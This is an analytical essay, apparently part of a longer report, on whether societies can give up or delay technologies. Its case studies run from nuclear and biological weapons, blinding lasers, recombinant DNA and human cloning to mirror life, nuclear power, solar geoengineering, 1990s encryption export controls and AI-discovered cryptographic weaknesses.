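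*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that the political effects of civilian nuclear power have discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons, even though it could have taught dozens of them the necessary skills. A country with a nuclear power industry has more trouble hiding a weapons programme and more to lose from sanctions. Policymakers who feared that nuclear power would spread the bomb largely created these effects, and the article suggests that their fear helped prevent what they predicted.

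None of this explains why some governments stopped wanting the bomb. Kincade points out that nuclear testing and deployment slowed in recent decades even as nuclear knowledge became easier to get. He credits supplier controls with part of the slowdown, but thinks domestic political decisions mattered as much or more. Argentina and Brazil, which both had suspicious nuclear programmes under military rule, fit his view. After returning to civilian government, they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. The taboo on using nuclear weapons probably helped too, because it makes them less useful to own.

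These causes are hard to separate because many of the controls, guarantees and treaties grew stronger over the same years. But Pakistan and North Korea were both poor and faced sanctions and export controls, and they still got the bomb because their leaders wanted it badly enough. Controls seem to have delayed determined governments without stopping them, so the small number of nuclear states is probably due more to how few governments stayed determined than to the controls.

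### The treaties in 2026

Great powers seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race, but the first attempt at a ban failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. According to the same study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

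Under that treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any, and they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty was weak at first. France, China and several countries with active programmes had not joined, and Bunk compares the treaty in those years to a white picket fence. Nearly every country has since joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

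Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every five years or so, and their last three conferences ended without agreement. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The NPT remains in force, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force.

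A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright. Its first review conference closed in December 2026 with a joint declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads, and at most it makes it harder for its members to decide later to acquire them.

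No other country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test in 2006. None of the nine countries that have them is close to giving them up.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The country had run a biological weapons programme since 1943, and its military had tested the weapons enough to take them seriously. Nixon ordered the stocks destroyed and restricted research to defence. Bill Joy later cited the decision as a precedent for relinquishment.

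Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had pressed the United States to give up biological weapons on moral and practical grounds. Officials also had strategic reasons. Biological weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. American research might also show poorer countries a cheap way to kill people in huge numbers, which a rich country with nuclear weapons had good reason to avoid.

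The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The convention also banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it did not provide for inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, signed it, and then expanded its own programme in secret. A civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992 and ordered it to stop, but foreign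 inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, the United States had no way to prove that it had stopped.

Was the ban worth having, then? Suppose that a state gives up a weapon, and compare this with keeping it. The state gains G if its rival gives up the weapon too and loses L if the rival cheats. If the chance of cheating is p, giving up the weapon pays on average when

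(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L).

The state can accept up to a 91 per cent chance that its rival will cheat if the loss is a tenth of the gain, but only a 9 per cent chance if the loss is ten times the gain.

L was small for the United States because it could threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack and didn't need biological weapons to deter one. Even if American leaders had known everything about Biopreparat, they would have had little reason to restart their programme. L would be enormous for nuclear weapons, which helps to explain why no great power has given those up in the same way. Nixon's decision is therefore good evidence that a state can abandon a feasible weapon, but weaker evidence that it would abandon one it relied on.

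Besides saving the United States money, the convention reduced the number of programmes, so fewer laboratories held dangerous stocks and fewer people learned how to make them. It also made the Soviet programme illegal, so the Soviet government had to hide it and then explain it once Pasechnik had revealed it. But Western governments may have felt safer than they were. A ban that all but one country obeys works well against a weapon that becomes dangerous when many countries have it, but it offers much less protection against a disease that could spread worldwide after an accident in one building.

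The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, but the chemical weapons treaty has one that Sandberg considers fairly effective. He thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons is limiting their spread for now, though the risk appears to be growing. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

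### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers were clearly feasible. The US Army was developing a portable one, and in 1995 a Chinese company was advertising another. The Red Cross and human rights groups campaigned for a ban, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that forbids laser weapons designed to blind people. It came into force in July 1998. The Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned a weapon "of military interest" before anyone used it in battle.

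The ban on blinding lasers has held well, and the usual explanation is that armies didn't much want the weapon. They already have many ways to stop an enemy soldier, and an army that blinds people can expect the same in return. States also gave up little, because the protocol allows lasers for aiming and for attacking equipment, even if they sometimes blind a person by accident. Sandberg notes that interest in blinding weapons appears low, and that militaries have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors, which may partly get round the ban.

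Low demand probably explains most of this success, but not why anyone had built blinding lasers. Armies often buy weapons of modest value if they are cheap and a rival might get them. The ban came before any army had trained units to use the lasers or manufacturers depended on the orders, so few people had much to lose by it. It also gave designers a reason to make lasers that dazzle without blinding. The case is therefore better evidence that governments can redirect work on a minor weapon than that they can prevent a decisive one.

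### Can people forget how to make a weapon?

A state that gives up a weapon may still know how to make it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi dispute the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they can't. If designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, and designers stop work without training successors, that knowledge will be lost when they die. Nuclear weapons will then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original process.

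The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories, without asking for secret information. The interviews, which MacKenzie describes in the article's reprint in *Knowing Machines*, suggest that designers could never rely on documents and computer programs alone. Designers said that even their best programs were approximations and knowing when to trust them took judgment. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers by one estimate and about seventy by another.

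The early history supports the same conclusion. Mackenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. When the United States opened a second laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff could read Los Alamos's records but had little experience and poor relations with the people who had written them. Livermore's first two tests failed, though partly because its staff had chosen to try something new.

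The Soviet Union set out to copy an American bomb using a detailed description from spies. Britain tried to copy the same bomb with the help of scientists who had worked on it. By MacKenzie's approximate dates, both countries took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
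| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Each country also had to produce its own bomb material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design, and few matched the urgency or budget of the wartime American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also admit that each later country's first test seems to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill is very hard to acquire.

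Many of the designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and wanted to show that their judgment depended on tests. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. A better objection is that most of the designers had worked on very refined weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a simpler weapon might need less skill.

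Some of the skill also exists outside weapons laboratories. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, countries that were not hiring unemployed Soviet weapons scientists drew part of their nuclear workforce from civilian nuclear power, which gave South African engineers useful experience. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a country also needs, among other things, bomb material, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A country could keep the skill and lose some of these, or the reverse.

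Anyone rebuilding the bomb would also know that it can work, whereas governments before 1945 had to gamble on that.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), the political scientist Nick Ritchie takes the idea of uninvention further. He describes a nuclear arsenal as a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that deteriorates unless people maintain it. This began to happen in the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest, military careers in nuclear work became less attractive, and experienced staff left the laboratories. Critics called this "erosion by design", and the government stepped in to reverse it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, by an anthropologist who began studying the Livermore designers in 1987, describes how the laboratories trained a new generation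 on simulations after testing ended.

The United States forgot how to make a classified weapons material called Fogbank, last produced in the 1980s. When it needed more in the 2000s, the country had kept few records, and nearly all the people who knew how to make the material had left. Relearning the process took years and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead. Weapons knowledge can therefore disappear even in a country that wants to keep it, though a rich laboratory can recover it.

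Ritchie concedes that a sufficiently determined disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons. Uninvention therefore delays rearmament without ruling it out. The delay could still be valuable, because if rebuilding took five years instead of five months, other countries would have much more time to notice and respond.

### Would AI preserve the skill?

In the 1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. Many AI programs then followed rules that experts had written down, so they could not use a skill that nobody could write down. Current systems learn from examples and can pick up patterns that no expert has described. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as machines take over skills. An AI system that could look at a failed attempt and suggest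 what went wrong would replace part of what an apprentice learns from a senior colleague, so less of that skill would be lost when the colleague retired.

Such an AI system still needs something to learn from, and governments keep the most useful records, those of past weapons tests, secret. A country that trained one on its own records before disarming would lose much less of its skill than MacKenzie and Spinardi expected. A country starting from nothing would be closer to Iraq before 1991, which had computers, imported equipment and a thorough collection of published research but was still short of skilled people. Better AI might have eased that shortage, but it would not have removed the main obstacle, getting enriched uranium. AI is therefore likely to shorten the time needed to rebuild nuclear weapons, but not to remove the need for scarce material. Biological weapons don't need any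 material that scarce, so a lack of skill has been a larger part of the protection against them, and AI could weaken that protection more.

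## Have scientists and governments held back civilian technologies?

Scientists and governments have held back some civilian technologies, for periods ranging from a few months to several decades. Giving up a civilian technology is easier than giving up a weapon in one respect, because a country is unlikely to lose a war for lack of it. But civilian research is harder to stop, because it goes on in universities and companies in many countries and is usually meant to produce something people want, such as cures or cheap electricity. Nixon, by contrast, could end a weapons programme with one order.

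### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Within two years other researchers had found a simple way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

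In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. The signatories had no legal power to enforce the pause, yet nobody seems to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. According to ORF Middle East, their guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The institutes issued the rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

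The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by less than a year, but the rules delayed some biologists for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to travel to a British military laboratory for strict enough containment. The California company Genentech assembled the gene from chemicals instead, which the rules didn't restrict in the same way, and put it into bacteria first.

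Berg asked scientists only to delay the experiments until they understood the risks. Few laboratories could do this work, and many of their leaders knew one another. His request didn't test whether they would have given up the technique permanently.

### Cloning and gene editing

People have gone without human reproductive cloning for much longer. Researchers in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Most governments condemned cloning people, and many banned it, though the United States never passed a federal ban. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

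Human cloning is probably possible, since Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two macaque monkeys. But they had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies, and anyone who tried this with women would have to expect most of the pregnancies to fail. Sandberg thinks the bans on human cloning succeeded simply because demand is very low. People pay an American company about $50,000 to clone a dog, so businesses will clone animals when customers want them. But disgust at human cloning may be one reason so few people ask for it, in which case low demand is partly a result of moral belief.

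Heritable gene editing is a harder case than cloning because far more people want healthy children than want clones. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can later pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Other scientists condemned him for exposing children to serious health risks for a doubtful benefit, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Sandberg cites both He and Elizabeth Parrish, an American company head who took an experimental gene therapy herself, as people who acted without state oversight.

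One scientist broke the norm, but no rush of imitators followed. More than 70 countries prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of the practice. In March 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a worldwide moratorium on it.

This restraint now looks less secure. In 2025 several American startups announced plans to work on embryo editing. One, Preventive, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and promised not to start a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. That May, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Both sides could therefore agree on a delay.

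Private money can also replace public money. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, including most work on embryonic stem cells. Sandberg recounts that private funders kept supporting the work, some American states paid for it to stop it moving abroad, and the field continues worldwide.

### Mirror life

Scientists have called for a halt to efforts to create mirror life, which nobody can make yet. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

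Public funders in the United States, China and Europe once supported work towards mirror life. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt and published a 299-page report on the risks. Some of them had done such work themselves. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that they begged colleagues to find a mistake in the report. One author, Sebastian Oehm, said an error would have been great for the world. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life, and a German biological safety committee had reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings.

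Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, compare the situation with mirror bacteria to that of January 1946, when governments asked the new United Nations to deal with atomic energy after the United States had already bombed two cities. They think the world is better placed this time because no mirror bacterium exists for anyone to give up, and nobody would lose much by never having one. Its clearest use would be to produce mirror molecules for medicines, and chemists can already make those molecules in other ways.

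Cuéllar and colleagues want funders to refuse to pay for the work, and they warn that unless enough funders agree, researchers will find one that is willing. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have already refused, according to ECOticias, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium.

No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years, as Ireland reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). It is hard to decide which earlier steps to forbid. Some researchers study mirror molecules as possible drugs, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Neither group wants mirror life, but progress in both fields could bring it closer. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. So far scientists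 have given up a distant goal that few of them still wanted. The choice will be harder if preventing mirror life also means giving up useful research.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has cost much more in countries that restricted it. The nuclear power instalment of *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, compares four countries that made very different choices. It treats nuclear power as a "resisted technological temptation", a case where someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them.

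After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government adopted, without public or parliamentary debate, a plan to run the country mainly on nuclear power. France now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last of them in April 2023.

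The United States never decided to stop building nuclear reactors. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964. Such campaigns grew into national organisations, but these could not win a national ban. Instead, regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. No company finished a reactor that it began in the 35 years after 1978. AI Impacts could not determine whether activists had intended this outcome or whether regulators had no incentive to care about cost.

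Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, adds two explanations. People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well. Companies also built too few plants to learn how to build them cheaply.

To estimate what Americans gave up, AI Impacts supposes that a fifth of their electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal, and that each megawatt-hour cost $20 less. The saving would be

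800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Coal kills about 25 people per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03. The switch from coal to nuclear power would therefore also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

These figures depend on American companies building reactors far more cheaply than they do now. South Korean companies have built them for about a quarter of the American cost. The figures also depend on what nuclear power replaces. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2022, so the imagined switch would now have to replace all the remaining coal power. Replacing natural gas would save very little money and about 2,000 lives a year. The lower estimates fit the present better than the higher ones, which suit the decades when coal dominated.

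The effects of closing reactors in Germany are easier to measure. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion.

Some of this restraint is now weakening. In 2025 Belgium repealed its law phasing out nuclear power, Italy's government drafted a law to bring nuclear power back, and President Trump ordered American regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Technology firms that need electricity for data centres are among the main backers of an American revival, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Opponents held nuclear power back in some countries for decades, but other countries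 kept building reactors.

### Cooling the planet

No country has tried solar geoengineering on a large scale. The most discussed method would use aircraft to spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the earth in a similar way. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) presents evidence that the method could start lowering average temperatures within months, although climate models give different results for its effect on rainfall in some regions.

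AI Impacts estimates that the worldwide benefits of geoengineering would be roughly a thousand times the direct cost. The geoengineering instalment of its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) also considers who would gain by paying for it, and suggests that a large country acting alone might come out about $10 billion a year ahead. A coastal city could protect itself just as cheaply by building levees. An oil company might gain a little, but it could lose customers in the backlash.

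Scientists at first held back solar geoengineering by not writing about it. They published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. Opponents have since concentrated on outdoor experiments. In 2015, Harvard researchers began planning to release a small amount of chalk from a high-altitude balloon. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* recounts that Indigenous and environmental groups stopped a test flight in Sweden and that the team gave up in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, halted an experiment that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. Governments don't want to use an untested technology, but opponents object to the tests partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe.

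Private companies have been less cautious. An American startup, Make Sunsets, began releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. Mexico's government announced that it would ban the practice, and the company moved to the United States, where it was still launching balloons in February 2026. It has shown that one small firm can ignore a norm, but it told American regulators in 2025 that its balloons had released only about a tenth of a ton of gas, and cooling the planet would take millions of tons. Kloosterman reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

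Stardust Solutions, an Israeli and American company, is much better funded. It has raised $75 million since 2023 and hopes that governments will pay it to spray particles. It kept their composition secret until May 2026, when it revealed that they were silica spheres half a thousandth of a millimetre across, as Hiar reported in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026). In a 2023 presentation to investors, the company described a scenario with full deployment by 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though it says this no longer reflects its thinking. Stardust planned to begin tests in April 2026 that would draw air into a modified aircraft and mix it with particles on board, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit on geoengineering governance, objects that the company is writing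 its own safety standards and judging itself by them.

The taboo on discussing geoengineering has mostly gone. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a Reykjavik summit on climate intervention that more than 250 people attended in October 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy, which refuses to fund mirror life, organised the summit. A British government agency is spending £57 million on geoengineering research that includes a few small outdoor experiments.

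The law on geoengineering lags behind the technology. Governments have considered two resolutions on it at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes federal oversight as limited. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* counts 70 similar bills in 29 states in the latest legislative session, of which one passed. The federation attributes the bills largely to a false belief that aircraft already spray chemicals on the public.

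A rogue actor is still unlikely to take control of the climate, according to research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). Planes would have to keep flying for years in full view of other countries. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China could stop such an attempt if they wanted to.

### Encryption in the 1990s

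Governments can watch for aircraft and power stations, but software is much harder to control. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for the purposes of export. Companies could generally sell software abroad only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit system has

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys.

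Computers testing a million keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 13 days. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^25 years. The 40-bit export limit therefore left foreign customers with encryption that a spy agency, or a determined student, could break. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in eight days.

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had already undermined the policy. In 1991 he released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Supporters printed PGP's code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the software. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in January 2000 the government lifted most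 of the restrictions. Sandberg attributes the failure to how easily people could move algorithms and code, and to the growth of online trade.

While the controls lasted, they left many people with weaker encryption than they could have had, and some software still supported the weak versions long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

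### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before making the announcement. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both promised to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

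The US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' statement announced restrictions on access to the findings but no pause. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

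In the 1990s the government was trying to contain methods that anyone could read about in a library. The companies have a better chance of containing theirs because they have not published what they are withholding. Earlier secrets of this kind lasted for very different lengths of time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption that three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented and published four years later. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the National Security Agency's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990.

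Few people worked on cryptography in the 1970s, but two companies have now made findings of this kind at about the same time, so others with similar models may soon do the same. If the chance that an outsider rediscovers a method is 3 per cent a month, the chance that it is still secret is 69 per cent after one year and 33 per cent after three. The secret has to last only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems, so the speed of replacement matters as much as the secrecy. Goldwasser's argument is therefore stronger against a long pause in research than against withholding the methods for a year. If outsiders are likely to find more weaknesses anyway, defenders need to know about them too.

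### When do bans hold?

Sandberg concludes from a longer list of restrictions that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. He finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved.

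| Technology | Large, visible equipment? | Demand | Who decides | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Strong | A small group of laboratories | A pause of months, then rules |
| Human cloning | No | Very weak | Many clinics and governments | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Moderate | Many clinics and companies | Three children from one scientist |
| Mirror life | No, but research is costly | Very weak | A few funders and laboratories | Nobody known to be trying |
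| Nuclear power | Yes | Strong | Each national government | Held back in some countries |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes, at full scale | Uncertain | Several large countries | No large-scale use |
| Strong encryption | No | Strong | Anyone with a computer | Controls collapsed |

Strong encryption in the 1990s met none of the conditions for a successful ban, and controls on it failed. Human cloning needs only a laboratory and a clinic, and no central authority decides about it, so low demand alone seems to have been enough to hold it back. Demand for recombinant DNA was not low, and the work did not need large equipment, but a few scientists could speak for most of the field, which was enough for a short pause.

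Sandberg's conditions are less useful for prediction than they first appear. Most technologies meet one condition and fail another, so someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a condition that explains it. Heritable gene editing is a fair test because its outcome is not yet known. It needs no large equipment, demand may be growing, and many companies and countries can decide for themselves, so the conditions suggest that the present restraint will not last.

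Other cases on his list complicate the rule that software can't be controlled. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. People could still get round the law, but it prevented a large American market from growing. Gambling software is easy to copy, but the businesses needed customers' payments, which the government could restrict through the banks.

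Sandberg also observes that bans affect research and business more than use. Drug laws have not stopped people taking illegal drugs, but they have drastically reduced scientific research on them. Scientists usually work in the open and need grants and the respect of their colleagues, whereas drug dealers are already breaking the law. This helps explain why a few protesters could stop Harvard's balloon, while Make Sunsets, which needs neither grants nor academic approval, carried on.

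### Does restraint succeed only where little is lost?

Someone who believes technology is inevitable can reply that people give up only technologies they hardly want or can replace. That is roughly true of human cloning and mirror life, but not of nuclear power when the alternative was coal, if AI Impacts is even approximately right about the deaths.

The group's third case, human challenge trials, is even harder to dismiss. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way, largely because of ethical rules that review boards enforce. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss at between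 100,000 and a million lives and at least a trillion dollars. Korzekwa says only "many thousands of lives" and "billions or trillions of dollars". These estimates are rough, but even the lowest is a large loss.

A better version of the objection is that restraint succeeds when the people who decide lose little by it, even if everyone else loses a lot. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt his own cases. It isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines a month earlier, and a review board gains nothing from a faster trial. When Germany closed its reactors, the extra air pollution killed people nobody could identify, while politicians could see the protesters in the street. Under the encryption controls, by contrast, software companies knew which sales they were losing, and they lobbied until the government relented.

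This version fits the evidence well but not perfectly, since cheaper nuclear power would also have saved electricity companies and their customers billions of dollars. It still leaves considerable room for restraint, because governments can influence who profits from a technology. Stardust's investors will make money only if governments buy its services. If the United States and China both promised never to buy them, the investors would have much less reason to pay for the research, even though cooling the planet would be worth just as much.

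Sandberg also warns that none of the bans he studied was completely effective. For most of these technologies, a few breaches matter little. A reactor in France doesn't undo Italy's decision, and He Jiankui's experiment endangered three children but not the rest of the world. But a single mirror bacterium that escaped and spread might cause a catastrophe, so a ban on mirror life would have to work better than any ban on Sandberg's list.

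## Can a technology be steered if it cannot be stopped?

If no ban is completely effective, people who fear a technology could instead try to change which technologies arrive before it. Bostrom's completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability if research continues, but it doesn't specify the order, which can determine how much harm a dangerous capability does.

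### Why order matters

Imagine a new disease that has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe until somebody has a reliable vaccine. If the disease becomes possible in year A and the vaccine is ready in a later year B, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^(B − A).

Even if nobody prevents the disease, the risk depends on when the vaccine comes. The risk is about 18 per cent if the vaccine comes ten years after the disease, about 10 per cent if it comes five years after, and zero if it comes first.

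Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they invented vaccines, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Chinese records describe inoculation against smallpox from 1549, only a few decades after those epidemics began. But a vaccine would have helped only if somebody had given it to the people who were dying. Sandberg also suggests that if space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living away from Earth by the time a nuclear war was possible. This example is less convincing, because a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth is far harder to build than a rocket.

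### Differential technology development

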